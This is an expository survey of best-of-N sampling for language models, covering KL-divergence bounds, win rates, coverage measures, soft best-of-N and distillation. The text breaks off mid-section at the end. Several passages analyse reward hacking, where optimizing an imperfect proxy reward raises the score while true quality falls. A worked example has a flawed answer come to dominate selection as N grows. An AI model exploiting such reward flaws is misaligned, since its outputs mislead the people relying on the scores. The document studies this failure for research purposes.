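# Best-of-N Sampling and Sharpening: What Selecting Among a Model's Own Samples Can and Cannot Achieve

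## Best-of-N sampling, imperfect rewards and coverage

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get a better answer from a language model without retraining it. The model writes N answers to the same question, a scoring program rates each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. Sharpening is a related method that uses the model's own confidence in an answer as the score. It can end with selecting an answer, or it can also train the model on the selected answers so that a single sample can later replace many.

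Neither method can return an answer that the model did not write, so their success depends on how often the model writes a good answer and whether the scorer ranks it highest. Suppose one answer in a hundred is good and the scorer never makes mistakes. A batch of 100 then contains a good answer with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, about 63%, and a batch of 500 almost always does. If only one answer in a million is good, about one batch of 500 in 2,000 contains one. In practice, scorers make mistakes, and a larger batch is also more likely to contain a bad answer with a high score.

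Theoretical results differ on how much harm the scorer's errors do. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N can fall short of the best result its scorer allows, and that a more careful selection rule closes the gap. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measured the share of pairwise comparisons won instead of average quality, and proved that plain best-of-N is then optimal, up to a logarithmic factor, if N is well chosen. Which result is more relevant depends on which assumptions fit practice.

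### Origin

The method entered language modelling through OpenAI's work on learning from human judgments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wanted a model that writes good summaries of Reddit posts. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries and used them to train a reward model, a network that takes a post and a summary and outputs a single score. Training adjusts the network so that the difference between two summaries' scores matches the log-odds that a person prefers the first.

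The researchers used the reward model mainly for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the summarising model until its outputs score well. To compare scorers, they used best-of-N as a simpler tool. They drew N summaries, kept the one with the top score, and had people judge the result as N grew. One scorer was ROUGE, an older automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary. Quality peaked at a smaller N under ROUGE than under the reward models, and at a much lower level.

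A year later, best-of-N was the main method in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). *WebGPT* trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web and write answers with references, then drew 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that a reward model ranked highest. Human judges preferred the largest model's best of 64 to the same model's single answers 68% of the time. For reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model, the figure was 58%. Best-of-N needed no further training, only more computation for each question. Nakano and colleagues suggest that it did well partly because the web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the model can visit many more sites than with one, and the reward model can rate what it found in hindsight.

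### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The simplest use of best-of-N sampling is still to select among a model's responses at inference time. This suits customers who can prompt a model but cannot change it. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car maker that wants to adapt another company's assistant to feedback from its own drivers.

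Best-of-N selection is now also used with agents, which are models that work through a long task with tools. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA (2026) ran several attempts at each task in parallel and had the same model pick one. The model's score rose from 62.7% to 71.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and from 24.6% to 34.5% on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test.

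On some tasks a program can measure the result directly, which mostly eliminates scoring errors. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, studied 12 such tasks, from graphics-chip code to formal proofs, with about 100 independent 12-hour runs on each. The gains still flattened, with 50 agents achieving between 81% and 100% of the improvement that 100 did. Much of this flattening is due to how slowly the expected maximum grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of 10 runs is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 100 is about 2.5. Wang and colleagues did better by applying best-of-N to teams of ten agents that share notes, which scored 27% higher on average with the same total of 100 agents.

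The other large use is choosing training data. A developer samples many responses, keeps the best and fine-tunes a model on them, so the sampling is done once for training instead of for every future question. Meta did this for Llama 2 in 2023 (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*). For agents, developers commonly keep every successful attempt, not just the top one, and Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) call this a standard training method in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*. *Marathoner* (2026), a typical case, ran Kimi K3 on some 53,000 tasks in three different agent programs and trained a smaller model on the 40,820 attempts that passed every test.

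A filter and best-of-N differ most when every attempt is bad. The filter then keeps nothing, while best-of-N still returns the highest-scoring attempt, which may not be the least bad. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) combines the two. It samples several chains of reasoning, selects the one that most helps a model predict a user's next item, and discards that one too if it does not help.

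### True reward, proxy reward and regret

The theory describes all this with a small vocabulary. A prompt $x$ is the text that goes into the model, and a response $y$ is the complete text that comes out. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every response for a given prompt. The language model that supplies the candidates is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$; many papers call it the base model. Best-of-N then has three steps:

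1. Draw $N$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_N$ independently from $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)$.
2. Compute a score $\hat r(x,y_i)$ for each one.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

The outcome is random, because the draws are, so best-of-N is itself a policy. With $N=1$ it is the reference policy.

The score $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which is the real quality of the response and which the algorithm never observes. True reward may be subjective, such as how helpful a reply is, or factual, such as whether a proof is valid. The proxy can be systematically wrong. For example, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was biased towards longer summaries. When an editor had improved a summary by shortening it, human judges preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of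 the time.

Selecting hard on such a score can make the outputs worse. Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the score that an early reward model gave to summaries. People liked the summaries better at first but liked them less as optimization continued, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This pattern, in which proxy reward rises while true reward falls, is called reward hacking, or in many papers overoptimization.

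Huang and colleagues measure the quality of a proxy by its mean squared error on responses from the reference policy:

$$\varepsilon^2(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y))^2\big].$$

The average is over the reference policy's responses because developers usually train reward models on such text. A large error on a response that the reference policy almost never gives therefore barely raises $\varepsilon^2$. But if the error makes the reward too high, best-of-N with a large $N$ returns that response far more often than the reference policy would.

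To measure a method's performance, the analysis uses a comparator policy $\pi^*$, which is some policy with high true reward. The method's regret is the comparator's average true reward minus its own. The comparator need not be the best possible policy, and the algorithm does not have to know it, since it is used only in the analysis. If the comparator always gives the perfect response but the reference policy almost never produces that response, no selection method can match the comparator. Theorems therefore relate the regret to how far the comparator is from the reference policy.

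Regret can also be defined using win rate instead of average reward. A policy's win rate is the probability that its response beats one from a fixed opponent, often the reference policy, with ties counting as half. It does not depend on the margin of each win.

### The KL penalty and the tilted policy

Developers who train a model on a proxy reward seldom maximise that reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

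$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\hat r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favours responses that are rare under the old one. Stiennon and colleagues include it to keep the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs near the reward model's training data, where the scores are more reliable.

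This objective has an exact solution, the tilted policy:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The new policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's reward and $\beta$ is the temperature, and then rescales the results to sum to one. If two equally likely responses have rewards 0 and 1, then at $\beta=1$ the better one rises from 50% to about 73%, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.11. At $\beta=0.1$ the better one rises to more than 99.99%. A very large $\beta$ leaves the reference policy almost unchanged.

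Best-of-N has no $\beta$, but $N$ plays a similar role. Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of the best-of-N policy from the reference policy is at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$, so a small $N$ keeps the two policies close.

### Three measures of coverage

A reference policy covers a comparator well if it gives the comparator's responses reasonably often. Measures of coverage use the ratio $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. A ratio of 100 means the comparator gives a response 100 times as often as the reference policy does.

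The measures differ in how they treat rare responses with a large ratio. For example, a prompt might have only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A 99.99% of the time and B 0.01%, while the comparator gives A 99% of the time and B 1%. The ratio is about 0.99 for A and 100 for B.

The coverage coefficient is the average ratio under the comparator. Weighting each response's ratio by the comparator's probability of giving that response, and adding up, gives

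$$C^{\pi^*}(x)=\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

For A and B it is $0.99\times0.99+0.01\times100$, or about 1.98. It equals one plus the chi-squared divergence, which is the average under the reference policy of the squared difference between the ratio and one. Sriraman and Block use this standard definition. Huang and colleagues put a factor of one half in front of it, so formulas from the two papers can be compared only after correcting for that factor.

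The uniform coverage coefficient, $C^{\pi^*}_\infty(x)$, is the largest ratio on any response. For A and B it is 100, even though the comparator gives the response with that ratio only 1% of the time. For whole texts, Huang and colleagues point out that the largest ratio can grow exponentially while the average ratio stays modest.

The $\mathcal E_M$ divergence adds up the comparator's probability in excess of $M$ times the reference policy's:

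$$\mathcal E_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \max\{\pi^*(y\mid x)-M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),\,0\}.$$

For A and B with $M=10$, $\mathcal E_M$ is $0.01-10\times0.0001=0.009$. Among $M$ draws, a given response appears with probability at most $M$ times its reference probability, and no selection rule can return it more often than it appears. Ten draws therefore yield B at most 0.1% of the time, while the comparator gives it 1% of the time, so every selection rule falls short by at least 0.9 percentage points, which is $\mathcal E_M$. Conversely, a modest multiple of $M$ draws is enough to imitate the comparator to within about $\mathcal E_M$ if the comparator's probabilities are known. Block and Polyanskiy worked out this link between $\mathcal E_M$ and the number of draws in 2023, and it is why Sriraman and Block prefer the measure.

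### The sample-and-evaluate model

A claim that no algorithm can do something depends on what algorithms are allowed to do. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) proposed a set of rules in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, and their 2025 paper adapted it to reward models. An algorithm may draw responses from the reference policy and see each response's proxy reward and its probability under that policy. It may not inspect the network's weights or steer the text during generation. Its computation is measured by the number of responses it draws.

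Best-of-N fits this description, as does any other method that selects from a batch of responses, however complex its selection rule. Counting the responses drawn ignores how much each one costs to generate, so a one-line reply and a 12-hour agent run each count as one. But the count gives a lower bound on the running time of any such algorithm. It also makes impossibility proofs feasible, because one can show that no algorithm can tell two situations apart until it has drawn enough responses.

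Access to probabilities is the less realistic part because, as Schweisthal and colleagues note, models behind a commercial interface typically return only text. Best-of-N with a reward model does not need probabilities, and Sriraman and Block work with a narrower version of the rule in which the algorithm uses only scores.

### A three-response example

A prompt with three possible responses is enough to put numbers on most of these ideas.

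| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.09 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Flawed | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

The proxy is exactly right about the mediocre response, slightly too low for the good one, and as wrong as it could be about the flawed one. Its mean squared error is

$$0.90\times0^2+0.09\times0.1^2+0.01\times1^2=0.0109.$$

More than 90% of that comes from a response that appears once in a hundred draws. A developer who looked only at averages would notice nothing, because the mean proxy reward over the reference policy's responses is 0.541 and the mean true reward is 0.540.

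Let the comparator be the policy that always gives the good response. Its true reward is 1, so the reference policy alone has a regret of 0.46. The coverage coefficient is $1/0.09$, about 11.1. The uniform coverage coefficient is the same here because the comparator gives only one response, so the average ratio is also the largest. The $\mathcal E_M$ divergence is $1-0.09M$ until it reaches zero at $M\approx11.1$; at $M=5$ it is 0.55.

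An algorithm in the sample-and-evaluate model has access to the second and fourth columns of the table but not the third, so it cannot distinguish this prompt from one where the response with proxy reward 1 really is the best.

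## The view that best-of-N trades reward against KL divergence almost optimally

Raising $N$ increases the reward of the returned responses, but it also increases the best-of-N policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Developers want this divergence to stay small because that suggests the model has kept most of its other abilities. They therefore compare methods by plotting average reward, or win rate, against KL divergence. No method can achieve a higher average reward than the tilted policy at the same KL divergence, but best-of-N has done surprisingly well in these comparisons. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) cite experiments in which it matched or beat more complicated reinforcement learning algorithms designed for the trade-off. They and several other groups explain this by showing that best-of-N comes close to the best that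 any method could do at the same KL divergence.

### The exact best-of-N policy

The explanation starts from an exact description of what best-of-N does. Beirami and colleagues derive one from ranks, assuming that no two responses have the same reward. Line up all possible responses along the interval from 0 to 1, from the lowest reward to the highest, and give each one a segment as long as its reference probability. Sampling from the reference policy is then the same as picking a uniformly random point $u$ and returning the response whose segment contains it. Best-of-N picks $N$ such points and keeps the rightmost. The rightmost point lies below $t$ only if all $N$ points do, which has probability $t^N$, so its density is $Nu^{N-1}$. A response whose segment runs from $F^-(y)$ to $F(y)$ therefore has probability

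$$\pi_N(y\mid x)=F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N.$$

In the three-response example, the mediocre response occupies the segment from 0 to 0.90, the good one from 0.90 to 0.99, and the flawed one the rest. At $N=17$, best-of-N selects the mediocre response with probability $0.9^{17}$, or 16.7%, the good one with probability $0.99^{17}-0.9^{17}$, or 67.6%, and the flawed one with probability 15.7%.

This formula depends only on the order of the rewards, so any change to the scores that keeps their order, such as doubling them, leaves best-of-N unchanged. The tilted policy also depends on the sizes of the rewards, which affects how close the two policies are.

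### The KL formula and its correction

If every point on the interval were a different response, the KL divergence would follow from the density alone. The reference policy has density 1 everywhere, so the ratio between the two policies at $u$ is $Nu^{N-1}$, and (with natural logarithms, as throughout)

$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N+(N-1)\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log u\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N},$$

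because the second integral equals $-1/N$. The result grows very slowly. It is 1.89 at $N=17$ and only 5.91 at $N=1000$. The coverage coefficient can grow much faster: Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a bound on the chi-squared divergence that lets it reach $N^2/(2N-1)$, or roughly $N/2$.

For years researchers, including Stiennon and colleagues and Nakano and colleagues, used $\log N-(N-1)/N$ as the exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. Best-of-N returns the worse output only when all $N$ draws produce it, which has probability $2^{-N}$. The better output's probability can at most double, from one half to one, so the KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69, however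 large $N$ gets. The formula already exceeds that value at $N=5$, reaches 1.40 at $N=10$ and keeps growing.

The error comes from treating every point on the interval as a separate response. Once the best response has been drawn, further draws can't change the output, but they can still move the rightmost point, and the formula counts that movement as KL divergence. Mroueh gives a general proof along these lines, using the fact that merging outcomes never increases KL divergence. The formula is exact if the reward has a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function and each response has its own reward. A model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has finitely many responses, so the formula always overstates the KL divergence at least slightly.

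The gap between the formula and the true KL divergence depends on how often draws repeat. Beirami and colleagues proved that if no response has probability above $\delta$, the gap is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. For a long answer with $\delta=10^{-9}$ and $N=1000$, that is about 0.002. More generally, they bound the gap by $2N(N-1)$ times the probability that two independent draws match, which is four times the expected number of matching pairs in the batch. If the best response has probability $\varepsilon$ and $N\varepsilon$ is large, the gap grows roughly like $\log(N\varepsilon)$.

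Such repeats are common when a question has a short answer. Beirami and colleagues tried four prompts on Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, with the model's own log-probability as the reward. For prompts whose answers vary little, such as a request for the capital of France, the formula was already loose at $N\approx20$. The exact KL divergence also does not always grow smoothly with $N$. In one of their constructed examples, the best of five responses has probability $10^{-4}$ and the other four share the rest equally. The KL divergence levels off near $\log 4$, about 1.4, and starts rising again only when $N$ is large enough for the samples to include the best response, at around 10,000.

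Computing the exact value requires the rank of every response, which nobody has for a real model. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only the reference probability $\varepsilon$ of the response that best-of-N returned:

$$\hat D(\varepsilon)=(1-\varepsilon)^N\Big(\log N+(N-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{N-1}{N}\Big)+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^N}{\varepsilon}.$$

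This expression is the exact KL divergence for a model whose best response has probability $\varepsilon$ and whose other responses are all individually negligible. If $\varepsilon$ is the probability of the best response, the expression is a proven upper bound for any model. In practice the samples may not include the best response, so the estimator uses the probability of the returned response and averages over repeated runs. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that this average is still an upper bound. They have no proof, but the bound held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. The estimate never exceeds the old formula, though it can vary a lot between runs when the returned responses have very different probabilities.

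The three-response example shows the size of the correction. At $N=17$, the formula gives 1.89, the estimator averages about 1.55, and the exact value is about 1.51. The table also includes win rates against the reference policy, measured by the proxy reward.

| $N$ | KL formula | Exact KL | Win-rate bound $N/(N+1)$ | Exact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 80.0% | 62.2% |
| 17 | 1.89 | 1.51 | 94.4% | 87.0% |
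| 100 | 3.62 | 3.14 | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 4.60 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The flawed response has the highest proxy reward, so the probability that the policy selects it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. Its reference probability is 0.01, so the exact KL divergence tends to $\log 100$, about 4.61, while the formula's value grows without limit.

The correction helps the case for best-of-N, because researchers who used the old formula plotted its reward at too high a KL divergence. Its true curve is at least as good as the published one.

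### The win rate and how close it is to the best possible

The win-rate bound in the table comes from comparing $N+1$ independent responses from the reference policy, $N$ for best-of-N and one for its opponent. If there are no ties, each response is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-N wins with probability $N/(N+1)$. Ties lower the win rate because each counts as half a win, and best-of-N would usually have had better than even odds. Beirami and colleagues proved that the shortfall is at most $(N-1)\delta/2$ when no response has probability above $\delta$. For large $N$, the shortfall approaches half the probability of the best response, so with two equally likely outputs the win rate never exceeds 75%.

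Whether $N/(N+1)$ is a good return for the KL divergence is a separate matter, and Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found that it is. They showed that best-of-N is essentially the tilted policy for a transformed reward. When repeats are negligible, this follows from rewriting the density:

$$Nu^{N-1}=N\exp\big((N-1)\log u\big).$$

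Best-of-N tilts the reference policy by the logarithm of a response's rank $u$, at temperature $1/(N-1)$. A policy's win rate against the reference policy is the average rank of its responses, so the policy with the highest win rate for its KL divergence tilts by $u$ instead. When $N$ is large, both policies put most of their probability near the top of the ranking, where $\log u$ is almost exactly $u-1$.

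The loss is small even for small $N$. Best-of-2 wins 66.7% of comparisons, and the best possible policy with the same KL divergence wins about 67.6%. For best-of-4 the figures are 80.0% and 80.4%, and at $N=17$ the difference is about 0.01 percentage points. These numbers assume that responses rarely repeat, but Beirami and colleagues found a similar result with only three possible responses, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The best-of-N and win-rate-optimal policies were visibly different distributions in that case, but their curves of win rate against KL divergence nearly coincided.

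Best-of-N is nearly optimal for its KL divergence, but not necessarily for the compute it uses. Beirami and colleagues compared it with a rule that keeps drawing until a response reaches a fixed reward threshold. If each draw meets the threshold with probability $w$, this rule needs $1/w$ draws on average, has a KL divergence of $\log(1/w)$ and wins $1-w/2$ of comparisons. At the same KL divergence as best-of-4, it wins about 74% of comparisons, while best-of-4 wins 80%. But when it averages four draws, it wins 87.5%, because it moves further from the reference policy. A developer who mainly wants correct answers from a fixed amount of compute, and can accept the larger divergence, has reason to prefer the threshold rule. The developer does need to know what threshold to set.

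### Average reward

Results for average reward are more mixed. Experiments had suggested that the gain in reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence, for best-of-N and reinforcement learning alike, and Mroueh showed that this is a ceiling set by the reference policy. The proof uses a standard inequality (due to Donsker and Varadhan), which holds for any policy $\pi$ and any $t>0$:

$$t\big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\big)\le \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\log\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{t(r-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r])}\Big].$$

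Suppose that the reward under the reference policy is sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with some standard deviation $\sigma$. The last term is then at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ and choosing the best $t$ gives

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

For best-of-N, the right-hand side is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2(\log N-(N-1)/N)}$. Since the KL divergence is roughly $\log N$, doubling this bound requires raising $N$ to about the fourth power. No algorithm can exceed the bound at the same KL divergence. A reference policy with heavier tails, which produces exceptional responses more often, would raise it.

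When the reward is normally distributed, the tilted policy reaches the ceiling exactly. Best-of-100 gains about 2.51 standard deviations, while the tilted policy with the same KL divergence gains 2.69. Best-of-100 therefore achieves 93% of the maximum, and best-of-10 achieves about 92%, so "almost optimal" seems a fair description.

It is less fair when most of the reward is concentrated in a rare response. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three responses, whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-N stays clearly below the optimal curve until $N$ is around 50. At $N=4$, it raises the average reward from 0.09 to 0.24, but the tilted policy reaches 0.32 with the same KL divergence. Best-of-N cannot take into account that the third response is far better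 than the second, so much of its KL divergence comes from moving probability from the worst response to the middle one, which adds little reward. By win rate, however, best-of-4 is almost perfect. It wins 72.3% of comparisons, which to one decimal place is the most that any policy could win at that KL divergence.

The claim that best-of-N is nearly optimal is strong for win rate, but for average reward it depends on how the rewards are distributed. This is consistent with best-of-N using only the order of the samples' rewards.

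### In what sense best-of-N approaches the tilted policy

Yang and colleagues proved a result about average reward that looks stronger, because it shows that best-of-N and the tilted policy are asymptotically the same. In their idealised setting, the model writes a sequence of $m$ tokens (words or pieces of words), each drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the sequence's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. The number of samples grows exponentially with length, as $N=e^{m\delta}$, so the KL divergence of best-of-N is at most $\log N=m\delta$. They compare best-of-N with the tilted policy whose KL divergence is $m\delta$.

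For such a model, only the frequency of each token in a sequence matters. The chance that a sequence from the reference distribution $p$ has the token frequencies of some other distribution $q$ is about $e^{-m\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}$. A batch of $e^{m\delta}$ sequences will therefore contain nearly every set of frequencies whose KL divergence from $p$ is below $\delta$, and almost none whose divergence is above $\delta$. Best-of-N picks the sequence with the highest reward from this batch, so it approximately maximises reward subject to a limit on KL divergence, which is what the tilted policy does.

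A further lemma turns similar rewards into similar policies. If a policy stays within the KL limit and its average reward is within $\epsilon$ of the tilted policy's, its KL divergence from the tilted policy is at most $\epsilon/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the temperature. Yang and colleagues conclude that

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac1m\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi_\beta)=0.$$

Because the difference is divided by $m$, the theorem shows only that the difference per token vanishes. The total difference could still grow with length, but more slowly than the length.

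The number of samples required is the larger obstacle to applying the theorem. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with three possible tokens, sequences of ten tokens and $\delta=0.11$, which takes about three samples. At the same $\delta$, sequences of a hundred tokens would take about 60,000. In practice, developers fix $N$ and responses are long, so the KL divergence available per token is tiny, and the theorem does not cover this case.

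Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended the proof of this limit to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones, provided that the reward is still a sum of local terms. This removes the least realistic assumption about the model, since real language models condition on context. However, a reward for correctness or helpfulness is rarely a sum over neighbouring tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also showed that, for a single draw with a continuous reward, the two policies coincide exactly only if the reward's distribution function rises exponentially up to a maximum. This means the reward must already be a scaled logarithm of the rank, which is the transformation in the result of Gui and colleagues.

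Mroueh gives a bound for finite $N$ and rewards between $-M$ and $M$. It contains the factor $e^{2M/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the temperature of the matching tilted policy. As the allowed KL divergence rises, $\lambda$ falls, and the factor can become so large that the bound is uninformative.

Simulations are more encouraging than these conditions might suggest. Yang and colleagues generated random reference distributions and rewards over more than 1,000 outcomes, and the KL divergence between best-of-N and the matching tilted policy never exceeded 0.01 for $N$ up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, the divergence stayed below 0.5, which is consistent with the larger failures that Mayrink Verdun and colleagues found with three outcomes. However, random rewards are unlikely to be as lopsided as the ones Mayrink Verdun and colleagues used, and the simulations do not test whether real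 rewards are that lopsided.

### Soft best-of-N

Mayrink Verdun and colleagues propose a variant that closes the gap in average reward. Soft best-of-N draws $N$ responses as before, but then picks one of them at random, choosing response $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{b\,\hat r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^N e^{b\,\hat r(x,y_j)}}.$$

$b$ is an inverse temperature. At $b=0$, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, so the result is an ordinary sample from the reference policy. As $b$ grows, the choice concentrates on the highest score and the method approaches best-of-N. If $b$ stays fixed and $N$ grows, the method approaches sampling from the tilted policy with temperature $1/b$. Unlike best-of-N, the method uses the sizes of the rewards, and a developer can adjust $b$ continuously, whereas $N$ must be a whole number.

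For rewards between 0 and 1, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues proved that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{1/b}\,\|\,\pi_{N,b})\le\frac1N\sinh^2\!\Big(\frac b2\Big),$$

where $\pi_{1/b}$ is the tilted policy and $\pi_{N,b}$ the soft best-of-N policy. They also showed that the rate $1/N$ cannot be improved in general. At $b=1$ and $N=100$ the bound is below 0.003. At $b=10$, a much more selective setting, it is about 55 for the same $N$, and getting it below 0.1 would take some 55,000 samples. Soft best-of-N is therefore a cheap way to imitate a mild tilt and an expensive way to imitate a strong one.

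Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound how far the method moves from the reference policy:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{N,b}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\log\frac{N}{1+(N-1)e^{-b}}.$$

This is because a response with reward $r$ is sampled alongside $N-1$ others, each with a weight of at least $e^0=1$, so its chance of being picked is at most $e^{br}/(e^{br}+N-1)$. It could have appeared in any of $N$ positions, so its probability rises by a factor of at most $N/(1+(N-1)e^{-br})$. This factor is largest when $r=1$, and the logarithm of that largest value bounds the KL divergence.

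The bound is zero at $b=0$ and approaches $\log N$ as $b$ grows, which is slightly above the $\log N-(N-1)/N$ known for best-of-N itself. It never exceeds $b$, however many samples are drawn. With 17 samples and $b=1$, it is about 0.90. Aminian and colleagues recommend the method when the reward model is poor because it limits the distance in this way.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-N

If best-of-N is close to optimal, its main drawback is that it requires drawing $N$ responses for every question. Distillation avoids this by training a model to imitate best-of-N in a single sample. Meta did this for Llama 2 by fine-tuning on selected responses, and newer methods go further by using the formula for the best-of-N policy.

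When repeats are rare, a response's probability under best-of-N is about $N F(y)^{N-1}$ times its reference probability. A trainer can estimate the rank $F(y)$ by sampling responses from the reference policy and finding the fraction that score lower. Best-of-N is then approximately the reference policy tilted by $(N-1)\log F(y)$, so ordinary reinforcement learning can approximate it by using $\log F(y)$ as the reward and penalising KL divergence from the reference policy. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so the target doesn't depend on the reward model's arbitrary scale.

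*BOND*, by Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), combines two measures of the mismatch between the trained model and this target. One is the KL divergence averaged over best-of-N's responses, which rewards the model for imitating all of them. The other is averaged over the model's own responses, and penalises it for producing text that best-of-N would rarely return. Variational best-of-N, by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, uses the second. BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues, also trains a model to mimic the best-of-N distribution. Gui and colleagues report that, with $N=8$ on single-turn conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, BoNBoN won far more comparisons than other training methods that changed response length as little. Length was not part of the goal, so a small change in it suggests that training left other properties of the text alone.

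A distilled model answers with one sample, but training only approximates the target distribution. The theorems describe that target, so how close a given model gets to it has to be measured.

### The main objection

All of these results measure success by the same reward that selects the response. Yang and colleagues assume that this reward is the right one, and the KL formula does not involve the reward's values. In the three-response example, best-of-1000 wins 99.5% of comparisons when the proxy reward is used to score them, because it returns the flawed response almost every time.

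Aminian and colleagues therefore object that the method's value depends critically on the quality of the proxy. A small KL divergence gives only limited protection. At $N=17$ the divergence is about 1.5, and the flawed response has already risen from 1% of answers to 16%. Mroueh extends the square-root bound to true reward by adding a term of at most $2\varepsilon$, provided the proxy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward on every response. But this bound only limits how much the true reward can rise, and it allows the true reward to fall.

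## The view that best-of-N is suboptimal when the reward model is imperfect

Huang and colleagues score best-of-N by true reward instead of by the reward it selects with, and the three-response example shows how much that changes. Best-of-N returns the flawed response, worth 0, whenever the batch contains it. Otherwise it returns the good response, worth 1, if the batch contains that, and the mediocre one, worth 0.5, if not. Its average true reward is therefore

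$$1\times(0.99^N-0.9^N)+0.5\times0.9^N=0.99^N-0.5\times0.9^N.$$

| $N$ | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 17 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

True reward peaks at $N=17$, and from $N=62$ onwards best-of-N does worse than a single sample. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the proxy has no reason to stop increasing $N$.

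Even at the peak, the regret against a comparator that always gives the good response is 0.24. About 0.08 of that comes from batches with only mediocre responses, and about 0.16 from batches with a flawed one. A larger $N$ reduces the first loss and increases the second. Huang and colleagues derived general bounds for this trade-off and proved that, on some problems, best-of-N does worse than another algorithm could.

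### The regret that no algorithm can avoid

Some of the regret comes from errors in the reward model, and no selection rule can remove it. If the reference policy gives a response with probability $1/C$, an error of $\Delta$ on that response adds only $\Delta^2/C$ to the mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$, so the error can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt C$.

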